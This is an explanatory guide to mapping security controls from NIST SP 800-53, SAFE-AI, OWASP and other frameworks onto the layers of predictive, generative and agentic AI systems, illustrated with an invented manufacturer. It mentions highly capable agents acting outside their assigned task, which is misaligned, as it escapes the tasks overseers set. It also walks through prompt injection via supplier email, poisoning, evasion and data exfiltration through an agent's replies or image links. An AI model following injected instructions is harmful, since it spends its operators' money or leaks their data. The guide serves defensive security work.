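# Mapping security controls onto the layers of predictive, generative and agentic AI systems

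## What a control mapping is and which systems it covers

A control mapping is a record, usually a table, of the safeguards around an AI system. Each entry links one safeguard to the part of the system it protects, the threat it should reduce, and the person or team responsible for it. Security teams make these tables because auditors, customers and managers ask which safeguards protect a given part against a given attack and who is responsible for them, which a plain list of safeguards does not show.

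A plain list of controls can mislead. Suppose a factory runs a model that reads vibration sensors and a chatbot that reads suppliers' documents. On its security checklist, "input validation" is ticked because a filter rejects impossible sensor values. The filter works, but it doesn't stop malicious instructions in a supplier's PDF. A mapping shows this gap because the team has to write down which inputs the filter checks and which attack it stops.

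OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from an open community of software-security practitioners, states that "the model is not the system". An AI product combines data, one or more models, prompts, tools and ordinary servers, so a team learns little about the other parts from a good test result for the model. OWASP therefore advises teams to record responsibilities for each component, because one product may contain both a model the company trained and one a supplier hosts.

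Even a full mapping does not prove that a system is safe. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that common machine-learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs that some cryptography has. People adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them. An entry in the table means that a control exists at that spot, but only testing can address the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the control is applied.

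### Controls, catalogues, baselines, overlays and tailoring

The vocabulary comes from information security, and fire safety offers a close parallel. A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard that lowers a stated risk. A smoke alarm is a technical control, and an evacuation drill is an organisational one. A control catalogue is like a fire authority's numbered list of every precaution it recognises, which is far more than any single building needs. The baseline is the set that the authority assumes in every building of a given risk level, such as an ordinary block of flats. Many hospital patients cannot walk down the stairs, so the authority publishes an adapted set for hospitals, called an overlay. Tailoring is the process of adapting the controls, such as adding a flashing light to the alarm on a ward for deaf patients or holding the drill every three months instead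 of once a year as in the flats.

The catalogue cited most often in AI security is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which contains hundreds of controls for all kinds of information systems. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides three security baselines drawn from it, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and a privacy baseline that applies at every impact level. According to *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from NIST's project to write overlays for AI, the writer of an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them for particular risks, adds guidance for implementers, and fills in the values that the catalogue leaves blank.

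Two controls in NIST's (2026) draft outline for predictive AI show how modest the tailoring can be. One is least privilege (AC-06 in the catalogue), the rule that nobody gets more access than the job needs. The draft keeps the requirement unchanged but adds guidance that it covers software services and AI agents as well as people, and that organisations should consider giving each training pipeline its own unique identity. The other is vulnerability scanning (RA-05), where the catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan. The draft proposes scanning at deployment, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and otherwise at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk. Both controls are already in the moderate baseline, which the draft assumes an organisation has in place, so the overlay only has to cover what AI changes.

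### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

NIST describes predictive AI as using statistics and machine learning on historical data to forecast outcomes, trends or behaviour. Its examples include credit underwriting and screening job applications. These systems return a score, a class or a forecast. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images, audio or video, in response to a user's prompt. AI agent systems make decisions and take actions towards complex goals with limited human supervision. NIST has a further use case for several agents that coordinate their work.

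These labels describe what a system does, regardless of the model inside it. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can also do predictive jobs, such as classifying a text as positive or negative. Their taxonomy has only two classes, predictive and generative, and treats agents as a form of generative AI. That is reasonable because an agent is usually a language model in a loop, where a program carries out the action specified in the model's output and feeds the result back to the model. NIST's description of agents relies on abilities such as reasoning and planning, which a security team would struggle to verify. An easier test is that, for security purposes, a system is agentic if the model's output determines the next action at run time, rather than a programmer fixing it in advance.

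Take an invented manufacturer that runs one system of each kind.

The failure model reads temperature, vibration and motor current from factory machines and returns the probability that a machine will break down within a week. The company trained the model on its own sensor history and retrains it on what technicians find when they open the machines. When the probability passes a threshold, a fixed rule opens a work order. This setup is close to the predictive-maintenance use case in NIST's draft, which also covers automated work orders and model updates based on the maintenance machines actually needed.

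The technicians' assistant answers questions about faults and repairs. For each question, it fetches relevant passages from machine manuals and supplier documents and adds them to a language model's input, a technique known as retrieval. Another company hosts the model. The technician reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

The purchasing agent reads supplier email, checks the stock of spare parts and places orders. It too relies on a hosted language model. As first built, it can send an order without anyone reading it first.

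### Inputs, outputs and what happens next

The three systems differ most in what counts as an input, what counts as an output, and what follows if nobody intervenes.

The failure model takes a short row of numbers as input. Each number has a name, a unit and a physical range, so an engineer can write down in advance what a plausible row looks like. The model outputs one number, a score. The rule can then open a work order without a human, but it can do nothing else. An attacker who controls the score can cause a needless inspection or suppress a necessary one. Suppressing an inspection could be serious on a dangerous machine, but the company knows the short list of possible consequences beforehand.

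The assistant's input is text, which includes what the technician types, the designer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any passages the retrieval step fetched. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text from a web form runs as a database command. A range check cannot determine whether a paragraph in a supplier's document is information or an instruction. The output is also text, and a technician stands between it and the machine, but this is a safeguard only as long as the technician can spot a wrong answer.

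The purchasing agent has the same problem with inputs as the assistant, and its inputs also include the results of its own earlier actions. For example, a stock query returns a figure, which enters the model's input, and the next step depends on it. The agent's output is an instruction that other software carries out, so a hostile email can lead to a query, then a reply to the supplier, then an order, without anyone reading any of it. Nobody can list the possible sequences in advance, but the company can list the actions that the agent's permissions allow, which is why access matters so much for agents.

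A generative system can become agentic without anyone relabelling it. Vassilev and colleagues mention applications that use a model's output to build commands that run without supervision. If the manufacturer let the assistant's answers change machine settings directly, a mapping that still assumed a technician in between would no longer be correct.

### Four layers and the assets in each

A mapping needs names for the parts of a system, and four layers are enough for all three kinds:

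- The data layer holds training, tuning and test data, retrieved documents and stored memory.
- The model layer holds the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture, the configuration and the learned behaviour.
- The access layer consists of the identities, permissions, interfaces and network paths through which people, services and agents reach data, models and tools.
- The use layer is the point where inputs arrive and where people or programs read, display or act on outputs.

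At the manufacturer, the layers contain these assets:

| Layer | Failure model | Technicians' assistant | Purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Sensor history, repair records, test set | Manuals, supplier documents, the search index over them, test questions | Stock records, supplier price lists, notes the agent keeps between runs, test cases |
| Model | Weights, list of input variables, software libraries | Hosted model and its version, system prompt, settings | Hosted model and its version, system prompt, descriptions of the available tools |
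| Access | Accounts of the sensor gateway, the training job and the prediction service | Technicians' logins, reading rights on documents, key to the hosted model | The agent's own account, its rights in the mailbox, stock database and order system, key to the hosted model |
| Use | Incoming readings, the score, the rule that opens work orders | The question, the answer on the technician's screen | Incoming email, each call to a tool, the order that reaches the supplier |

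Some assets move between layers. A supplier's email belongs to the use layer when it arrives, but if the agent saves a note about it, the note belongs to the data layer. The note needs different protection because it can influence orders long after the email is gone, so a careful mapping lists both the email and the note.

The manufacturer cannot inspect or change the weights of the hosted models, so a supplier controls most of the model layer for the assistant and the agent and will be listed in the "who is responsible" column. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the agent's permissions. This division matches OWASP's account of what customers of a hosted model still have to secure.

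The four-layer division is a working scheme, and published frameworks divide systems differently. OWASP groups threats into those that come through a model's input, those that arise during development, and conventional attacks on the running system. The NIST draft sorts its controls into training, deployment and maintenance stages. Vassilev and colleagues list the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying it, and the software around it. Layers are practical because they tend to match the way companies divide up work, so data engineers, model developers, identity administrators and application owners can each recognise their own rows. They are less useful for showing when a threat applies. For instance, a false record in the sensor history can change the model if it is added before a retraining run, while after the run somebody might try to infer the history's contents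 from the model's answers.

### Five basic attacks

The threat column of a mapping draws on a small set of attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues define in more technical terms.

- *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it exploits the mixing of untrusted text with instructions from the designer. It is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email to the purchasing agent.
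- *Data poisoning* means altering or adding training or stored data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Somebody who could file false repair records might, over several rounds of retraining, teach the failure model to overlook a particular fault.
- *Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, while the model itself stays as it was. Slightly altered vibration readings that keep a failing machine's score below the threshold would be a case.
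- *Model extraction* is the use of many queries to learn a model's structure or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. It often serves as a step towards something else, because an attacker who knows the model can prepare stronger attacks on it.
- *Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be damaging in itself, for example when the training data came from patients with a rare disease.

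Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning in terms of training data. A broader definition that also covers documents and memory suits assistants and agents better, because a false page in a supplier's manual can affect answers as soon as the assistant retrieves it, without any retraining.

The manufacturer's systems are not all exposed to the same attacks. The failure model takes only numbers as input, so the mapping can mark prompt injection "not applicable" and give that reason. Evasion, which Vassilev and colleagues list among attacks on predictive systems, is a natural concern for this model. Membership inference probably matters little for sensor histories, unless the repair records name the technicians. Poisoning is a concern for all three systems, though the data at risk differs in each. Indirect prompt injection can affect both the assistant and the agent. A hostile sentence that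 causes the assistant to give a technician a bad answer could also cause the agent to spend money.

Stolen passwords and unpatched servers threaten AI systems too. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to the existing taxonomies of computer security. In a mapping, the baseline controls cover most of them, provided somebody has checked that those controls are in place.

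## Choosing a control catalogue and a way to divide the system

Most teams take the controls for their mapping from a published scheme. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of numbered controls that an auditor can check one by one. Other schemes list threats, desired outcomes or general principles, so the team has to find or write the controls itself. Schemes also divide an AI system differently, which determines how much a team must adapt the entries to fit the four layers of data, model, access and use.

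Whether a scheme treats predicting, generating and acting separately also matters to the manufacturer. If one set of controls covers all "AI systems", the team has to work out how each control changes from the failure model to the purchasing agent.

### NIST's overlays and their timetable

NIST (2025) opened its overlay project on 14 August 2025 with a concept paper. It proposed five use cases: predictive AI, generative AI, single-agent systems, multi-agent systems and controls for AI developers. This division suits the manufacturer well.

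In the January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST turned the use cases into a planned series of reports, in this order:

- NISTIR 8605, overview and methodology
- NISTIR 8605A, using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- NISTIR 8605B, adapting and using generative AI
- NISTIR 8605C, controls for AI developers
- NISTIR 8605D, agents, both single and multiple

NIST first aimed to release a public draft of the first use case in early fiscal 2026 (autumn 2025). It then planned to issue drafts of 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended on 30 June 2026. On 2 December 2026, the project page still offered only the concept paper and the January outline. NIST wants to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. A company that runs an agent today should not wait for the agent overlay, because it comes last and the series has already missed two dates.

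On 20 October 2026 NIST also renamed the project from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems" (*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, 2026). An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order keeps the existing federal definition of AI, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), so the new name does not change which systems count. NIST did not update its older documents, which use the abbreviation COSAiS, so a search for the drafts may need both names. A mapping is easier to maintain if it cites report numbers such as 8605A.

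NIST first matches the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, then identifies the controls it assumes an organisation already has, and finally tailors the selected controls to the use case. The assumed controls are the whole moderate baseline, though NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption. A company that has never worked through the baseline would get little from the overlay alone.

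The outline also contains little tailoring. NIST wrote out 11 controls in full as examples, five of them from the moderate baseline, but did not change the wording of any requirement. It added new discussion text to all 11 and suggested values only for vulnerability scanning. It lists another 48 controls by name only, as candidates. These include input validation, output filtering and provenance, so the overlay does not yet provide any tailoring for them.

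The finished overlays will be voluntary. NIST describes them as a starting point from which organisations may take as many or as few suggestions as they need.

### Dividing by component, role, stage or threat

The nearest substitute is *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which MITRE published in April 2025, before NIST announced its project. MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. *SAFE-AI* recommends controls from SP 800-53 for threats specific to AI. It takes many of those threats from ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems.

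The framework divides a system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure, network, computing power and storage), the AI platform (the application, AI software and operating system), the AI model and AI data. For each threat, it lists the controls that address it in each element, since the guidance for a single control often differs between elements. The framework changes three of the seven steps in NIST's Risk Management Framework (prepare, select and assess) and leaves the others largely unchanged, so an assessment team can keep most of its usual process.

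Kressel and colleagues intend every risk to belong to at least one of the four elements. But they define AI data as the data used for training and tuning, which excludes the manuals that the technicians' assistant retrieves and the notes that the purchasing agent keeps between runs. The manufacturer could classify both as part of the platform, or as storage in the environment, but might then overlook the controls against poisoned data. A team that adopts SAFE-AI for a language-model application should widen the data element to include retrieved documents and memory.

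Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has a risk map with a similar division into data, infrastructure, model and application. Google has since contributed it to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. The map helps readers find risks and decide whether the model's developer or the company using the model should address them. However, its controls are short descriptions, and an auditor would want more exact ones.

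The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, deals mainly with who is responsible for what. It extends the association's older controls for cloud services and has a separate domain for model security. Version 1.1 gives guidance by role, so a company that builds an application on somebody else's model can see what it has to do and what it should ask of the provider. This guidance is more useful for the assistant and the agent, where a supplier controls most of the model layer, than for the failure model, where the manufacturer holds nearly every role itself.

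European schemes are more often organised by life-cycle stage or by how general the guidance is. EN 304 223, a standard announced in January 2026 by the European standards body ETSI, sets out thirteen principles across five stages, from design to end of life, and assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a framework in June 2023 with three layers: ordinary IT security, security specific to machine learning, and advice for particular sectors such as energy and health. The international standard ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025, so a company should check its status with ISO before writing it into a contract.

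NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is easy to confuse with the overlays, but it applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a list of outcomes that organisations should reach, to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to follow it with an initial public draft, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. The draft gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first area directly concerns a control mapping. The profile is non-binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care. The profile could help a manager decide which gaps to close first, but an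 engineer would still need a control catalogue.

OWASP starts from threats, and its AI Exchange, the project behind the overview cited earlier, describes each threat together with the controls against it. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative has produced five further documents on agents alone, including a list of ten main risks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes some of the controls: a policy check before each tool call, credentials that expire quickly, and a way to restore an agent's memory to an earlier state. The paper also reviews ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework by two authors at Amazon Web Services and a good example of a vendor's approach. The framework lists nine threats to agents and six control strategies against them, such as network segmentation, integrity checks and logs that nobody can alter. It is most concrete about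 infrastructure, where a cloud company has plenty of experience, and weakest on what happens inside the model.

A more modest option comes from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that maintains a prioritised list of general security controls. CIS and two security vendors have issued companion guides for language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* is the partners' own press release, so its claims about usefulness deserve some caution. The division into models, agents and MCP is sensible, and a company that already uses the CIS list can keep using it.

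The table maps these schemes onto the four layers. It leaves out three documents that do not divide a system into parts: EN 304 223 is organised by stages, ISO/IEC 27090 gives general guidance, and the Cyber AI Profile is organised by outcomes.

| Scheme | Data | Model | Access | Use | Separates the three kinds? | Detail and best fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST overlays | Training and test data | Weights and configuration | Access control family | Input validation, output filtering | Yes, but only predictive has an outline | Numbered controls, for US agencies and suppliers |
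| SAFE-AI | AI data (training and tuning only) | AI model | Environment | AI platform | No | Numbered controls by threat, for users of SP 800-53 |
| SAIF risk map | Data | Model | Infrastructure | Application | Partly, with later additions for agents | Short descriptions, for a first review of risks |
| AI Controls Matrix | Data security and privacy | Model security | Identity and access management | Application and interface security | No | Controls by role, for cloud customers and providers |
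| ENISA's framework | Machine-learning layer | Machine-learning layer | IT security layer | Evasion, in the machine-learning layer | No | General practices, for European organisations |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Development-time threats | Development-time threats | Conventional attacks on the running system | Threats through input | Separate documents for agents | Controls by threat, for developers and security engineers |
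| CIS guides | Language-model guide | Language-model guide | MCP guide | Agent guide | Generative and agentic only | Prioritised steps, for smaller security teams |

The access column fits worst because "environment" and "infrastructure" include servers and storage as well as the identities and network paths that make up the access layer. A team that copies entries from those schemes should check whether each entry is about who can reach something or about the machine it runs on. Ordinary baseline controls usually cover the machine.

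### How far to trust a ranking of frameworks

Picking the framework with the best score would be convenient, and Nguyen and colleagues have scored 16 of them. They describe their comparison as the first empirical one for systems of several cooperating agents. They submitted it to NIST in response to a request for information.

They started from an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They used a generative model to generate about 1,700 threats from it, and a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the threats for accuracy and relevance. The final taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories. For each threat, a framework received one point for minimal guidance, two for moderate or indirect coverage, and three for a direct and specific countermeasure. "Coverage" is the share of threats on which a framework scored at least two.

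The table shows the published coverage of seven frameworks. The last column gives the share of threats with three points, which in most rows can be derived by subtraction from the paper's other figures.

| Framework | Coverage | Direct countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
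| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| ENISA's framework | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, with the attack taxonomy | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | 40.9% | 0% |

ENISA's result is the oddest. Its framework covers half of the threats and ranks first of all 16 in the timing and monitoring category, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it has no guidance on prompt injection, exploiting trust between agents, or the security of approval steps. It dates from before modern agents were common.

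The scoring rules explain most of this. General advice on access management or logging can count as indirect coverage of an agent threat, and indirect coverage accounts for 96 of the 98 threats ENISA covers. The injection category contains only seven of the 193 threats, so a framework that covered none of them would lose less than four percentage points. ENISA ranked first in timing and monitoring with an average of only 1.83 points, which is below "moderate".

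Nguyen and colleagues state that the Government Accountability Office's framework, a 2021 guide for auditors, provides no specific technical controls. It still reaches 40.9%, all of it from two-point scores. If only three-point scores counted, ATLAS would move from fourth place to second and ENISA would fall behind NIST. OWASP's agentic documents would stay first.

The scores also call for caution because the paper does not name the people who did the scoring or report how often two scorers agreed, and careful readers can differ on what counts as "indirect coverage". A second scorer could easily reverse the four-threat gap between ENISA and NIST. One claim in the abstract, that no framework covers a majority of any single category, cannot be right as written, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all threats must cover more than half of at least one category. The claim may refer to averages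 over all 16 frameworks, which are low.

The threats are plausible attacks derived from descriptions and, according to the paper, may not correspond to confirmed weaknesses in any product. Nobody tested whether covered threats were harder to carry out. The 16 do not include SAFE-AI, the AI Controls Matrix, SAIF, EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 27090.

So the study is useful for deciding which documents to read. OWASP's agentic documents rank first by either way of counting, which is a fair reason to consult them for the purchasing agent, but a difference of a few percentage points does not justify choosing one framework over another.

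### Do agents need new controls?

People disagree about which scheme to choose because some hold that existing controls are enough if they are tailored well, while others think that agents create threats for which the old catalogues have no control.

NIST mostly takes the first view, maintaining that organisations can manage risks to AI systems with methods similar to those for any software. The CIS guides and SAFE-AI take the same approach. There is a strong practical argument for it, because companies have assessors, tools and contracts built around existing catalogues, and a separate catalogue for AI would make them do much of the work twice. The 11 examples in NIST's outline also support this view, since none needed a change to the requirement.

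But those examples all concern predictive AI, the easiest case. For agents, the best evidence against the first camp's approach is Nguyen and colleagues' review of a July 2025 US Defense Department guide. The guide tailors an existing government control catalogue to AI, so it directly tests that approach. The reviewers found it strong on infrastructure, such as server configuration, software supply and logging. But they found no applicable control for several threats to agents, including prompt injection from web pages and misleading descriptions of tools. One reason they give is that the catalogue's access rules are designed for systems where an administrator sets permissions, while agents may in effect grant each other authority in conversation. The other is that its integrity checks detect altered files, but an attacker can manipulate a language model without altering any files.

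In the outline, NIST also asks reviewers to point out gaps that may need controls outside SP 800-53. For incident response, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's existing guide and add a separate document on highly capable agents that act outside their assigned task during training and evaluation. In the report behind the road map, NIST warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

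"No applicable control" seems too strong for prompt injection, because some existing controls can limit its effects. Suppose a hostile email tells the purchasing agent to pay a supplier the company has never used. If the agent's account can't add suppliers, the payment fails even if the model follows the email's instructions. Least privilege, an old control, therefore works here. SP 800-53 also has an information flow control (AC-04), which a team could tailor to keep untrusted text away from sensitive actions.

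Now suppose the email causes the agent to order ten times too many bearings from an approved supplier, for a sum within its limit. The agent uses its own account and has all the permissions it needs. The company needs to check whether the order follows from the task it gave the agent, which identity and permission controls don't do. OWASP's agentic documents include a check of intent before a tool call. A team could file such a check under an existing number in SP 800-53, but it would have to write almost all of the requirement itself.

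This suggests that the team should keep the catalogue's control and its number if tailoring only adds explanation or fills in a value. If an assessor who knew only the catalogue's wording would test the wrong thing, the team should write a new control with its own number. The new control would still fit NIST's proposed format for overlay entries, which has a place for suggested controls from outside SP 800-53.

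By this test, the failure model probably needs no new controls. The assistant needs few, mainly for the documents it retrieves. The agent needs several, to check whether an action serves its task, to govern what it may store in memory, and to deal with the possibility that it will act differently on two identical requests. Such variation between runs also has the lowest average score of any category in Nguyen and colleagues' study, at 1.23 out of 3. Their scoring has weaknesses, but this finding is believable because most security controls are designed for systems that keep behaving as they did when tested.

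### Which scheme to choose

A supplier to the US government should begin with its contracts. SP 800-53 is widely used in federal security, but a contract may require something different or stricter. Agencies have written requirements from another NIST publication, SP 800-172, into contracts and grants for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* explains that NIST finalised a new revision of SP 800-172 on 13 May 2026, but the Defense Department's certification programme still relies on the 2021 version. Once the supplier knows which edition applies, it can use the SP 800-53 moderate baseline as its catalogue and SAFE-AI to find the controls that AI affects. The January outline helps with predictive systems, and OWASP's agentic documents substitute for the missing agent overlay.

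A European firm often has controls based on ISO/IEC 27002, the general international catalogue, and has no reason to replace them with an American one. ENISA's layer for ordinary IT security follows that catalogue, and its machine-learning layer is adequate for a system like the failure model. EN 304 223 is the better reference for customers who want a recent European standard, and its named roles help fill the "who is responsible" column. A firm using either still needs OWASP's material where a language model reads untrusted text or calls tools. ENISA's framework alone would leave the purchasing agent exposed to the attack that matters most for it.

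A small company that uses a hosted model should start with the CIS guides rather than the moderate baseline, which it probably lacks the staff to implement. It can then use the role guidance in the AI Controls Matrix to work out which questions to ask the model provider. The company can do little about the model layer, so its mapping should begin with entries for the documents it supplies, the accounts it hands out and the actions it permits, over which it has much more control.

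The manufacturer is large enough for SP 800-53 and trains one of its models itself, so it takes its control numbers from that catalogue. It keeps its own way of dividing the system into four layers and writes additional controls for the purchasing agent.

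## Building the matrix step by step

With SP 800-53 as its catalogue and the four layers as its columns, the manufacturer can start filling in the matrix. The work goes in this order:

1. Draw how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, and mark the trust boundaries.
2. List the components.
3. Classify each component as predictive, generative or agentic.
4. List the threats to each component.
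5. Select controls against those threats.
6. Assign each control to one or more layers.
7. Tailor the control to the component.
8. Name an owner.
9. Record the evidence that the control works, and the residual risk.

OWASP recommends starting in a similar way, by drawing the flows, listing what is at each point, naming an owner or supplier for every item, and using that inventory to look for threats. In practice, a team will go back and forth between steps, because a threat found in the fourth can reveal a component that nobody listed in the second.

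### Drawing the system and classifying its parts

A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parts of a system that different people control. A supplier's email crosses one when it reaches the purchasing agent's mailbox. The agent's input crosses another when it goes to the company that hosts the language model, and each order crosses a third when it goes to the supplier. The team should mark every arrow that carries content an outsider can write.

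The failure model has a boundary that is easy to miss, between the technicians' repair records and the training job.

Suppose the drawing also shows a component that the first inventory left out, a small classifier that sorts each email as an offer, an invoice or something else before the purchasing agent reads it. The manufacturer downloaded the classifier from a public repository and runs it on its own server, and everybody had thought of it as part of the mail system.

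The search index behind the technicians' assistant also needs its own line, separate from the documents. OWASP points out that someone who can write to an index can change what a system retrieves without touching any document. Deleting a document doesn't automatically remove its text from the index, so a withdrawn repair instruction could keep turning up in answers.

The purchasing agent now contains all three kinds of AI. The email sorter is predictive, the language model is generative when it drafts a reply, and the loop that calls tools is agentic. A supplier could attack two of them with one email by wording an invoice so that the sorter classifies it as an offer (evasion) and hiding instructions for the language model in the same message (prompt injection).

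People can disagree about the labels. OWASP calls a system agentic if a model can specify actions without a human approving each one, and gives a door-opening camera as a mild example. By that definition the failure model is mildly agentic, because its score can open a work order, but it is predictive under the narrower test that the model itself must determine the next action. The disagreement matters little if the team also records whether the component can trigger actions, reads untrusted content, keeps a memory or can send data out.

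### Finding the threats to each component

For the fourth step, OWASP offers a decision tree of questions about the system, each leading to one or more threats. The table applies six of these questions to the manufacturer.

| Question | Threat to consider | Failure model | Technicians' assistant | Purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model generative? | Direct prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes, the language model |
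| Does untrusted text enter its input? | Indirect prompt injection | No | Yes, supplier documents | Yes, supplier email |
| Who trains the model? | Poisoning, in-house or at the supplier | The manufacturer | The supplier | Outside parties, for both models |
| Does it classify? | Evasion | Yes | No | Yes, the email sorter |
| Can its output trigger actions? | Greater harm from the threats above | Yes, work orders | No | Yes, orders and replies |
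| Does it produce text? | Malicious code or links in the output | No | Yes | Yes |

The answers show which threats apply in theory. The team then has to judge which of them matter, and it helps to consider who has a motive to attack. OWASP uses the example of a patient who submits a photo of a skin condition. Most patients gain nothing from a wrong diagnosis, but one who wants compensation from a restaurant might. At the manufacturer, a maintenance contractor who earns a fee per repair could gain from false alarms, so evasion of the failure model deserves a row even if no outsider has a motive to attempt it.

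Some threats depend on a combination of components. An injected instruction can leak data only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model or a connected agent has access to something sensitive, and there is a way to send it out. OWASP calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The purchasing agent meets all three conditions because it reads supplier email, can look up every supplier's price list and sends replies. One supplier could try to obtain a rival's prices this way. Removing any of the three conditions would close that route.

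OWASP concludes that the risk needs no treatment if a leak is the company's only concern and the system has no way to send data to an attacker. That is sound, but the second condition needs checking. The assistant has no email tool, but if its answers can display web images, an image address could carry data to the attacker's server.

### Selecting controls and assigning them to layers

SAFE-AI is a convenient place to look for controls, because Kressel and colleagues identified 100 controls in SP 800-53 that AI may affect and arranged them by threat and system element. Their row "loss of models" concerns an attacker who destroys or corrupts a model. It contains ten different controls:

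| Control | Environment | Platform | Model | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC-03, access enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| AC-05, separation of duties | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AU-02, event logging | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| AU-03, content of audit records | – | – | Yes | – |
| CM-05, access restrictions for change | – | Yes | Yes | – |
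| CM-07, least functionality | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| SC-24, fail in known state | – | – | Yes | – |
| SC-37, out-of-band channels | Yes | – | – | – |
| SI-20, tainting | – | – | Yes | – |

The model column is the fullest, and Kressel and colleagues name write access as the main thing to control. Only AC-06 (least privilege) appears in all four columns, and the manufacturer would implement it differently in each. Few administrators should be able to delete the storage that holds the failure model's weights. The prediction service should be able to read the weights but not overwrite them, and only the release process should install a new version. The training job needs only read access to the sensor history. Each placement needs its own entry because a single tick beside "least privilege" would hide these differences.

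The row has no control for backups, although a backup is the obvious remedy for a destroyed model. Baseline controls may cover backups, but the manufacturer should check that its backups include the weights and their settings. According to Kressel and colleagues, the row's residual risk is that access controls do not deal with insiders and that tampering could go unnoticed.

Their row for "model poisoning" is much sparser, with one control, SR-03 (supply chain controls and processes), in the model column. In the text beside it, Kressel and colleagues recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and setting baselines for data distributions and performance, but the cells include none of these measures. They also count changes to the training data as a form of model poisoning, but they leave the data cell empty.

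A separate row on data poisoning partly makes up for this by listing five controls under data, including input validation. SR-03 is a sensible first control for the downloaded email sorter. It would do little to stop an employee from altering the failure model's weights, so the manufacturer would do better to use AC-03, AC-06 and CM-05 from the "loss of models" row.

An empty cell can therefore mean that the threat does not reach that part of the system, that another row has the control, that the baseline covers it, or that nobody has checked. A reader of a published framework often can't tell which. The manufacturer should leave no cell blank in its own matrix. It can write "not applicable" with the reason, point to the other row or the baseline control, or write "open" with a name and a date.

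Few companies can implement every control they find, so they need to decide which come first. OWASP suggests starting with the highest risks and with controls that are cheap and quick. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats they address. RAND presents the ranking as a starting point, since a company with different threats or existing controls would get a different order.

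### The catalogue entries for the main controls

Input validation, access control, output filtering and provenance tracking correspond to five entries in SP 800-53, two of them for access control. The last column shows how NIST handles each entry in its January 2026 outline for predictive AI.

| Entry | Title in the catalogue | Purpose in plain words | January 2026 outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
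| SI-10 | "Information Input Validation" | Check that inputs are valid before using them | Listed only |
| AC-03 | "Access Enforcement" | Make the system refuse what an account has no permission to do | Listed only |
| AC-06 | "Least Privilege" | Give each account only the permissions its task needs | Tailored |
| SI-15 | "Information Output Filtering" | Check that outputs match what the program should produce | Listed only |
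| SR-04 | "Provenance" | Keep a record of where components and data came from and what happened to them | Listed only |

People often confuse the two access entries. If the purchasing agent's account had full rights in the finance system, and the system correctly blocked everything outside those rights, the company would meet AC-03 but fail AC-06.

The outline also lists two enhancements, or optional additions, to the basic control SI-10. SI-10(03) is called "Predictable Behavior", and SI-10(05) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. SI-10(05) looks easy to apply to the sensor gateway and much harder for an agent whose job is to read email from suppliers. Kressel and colleagues write the same enhancement as SI-10-05 and the basic control as SI-10-00, so the identifiers need some care in a spreadsheet.

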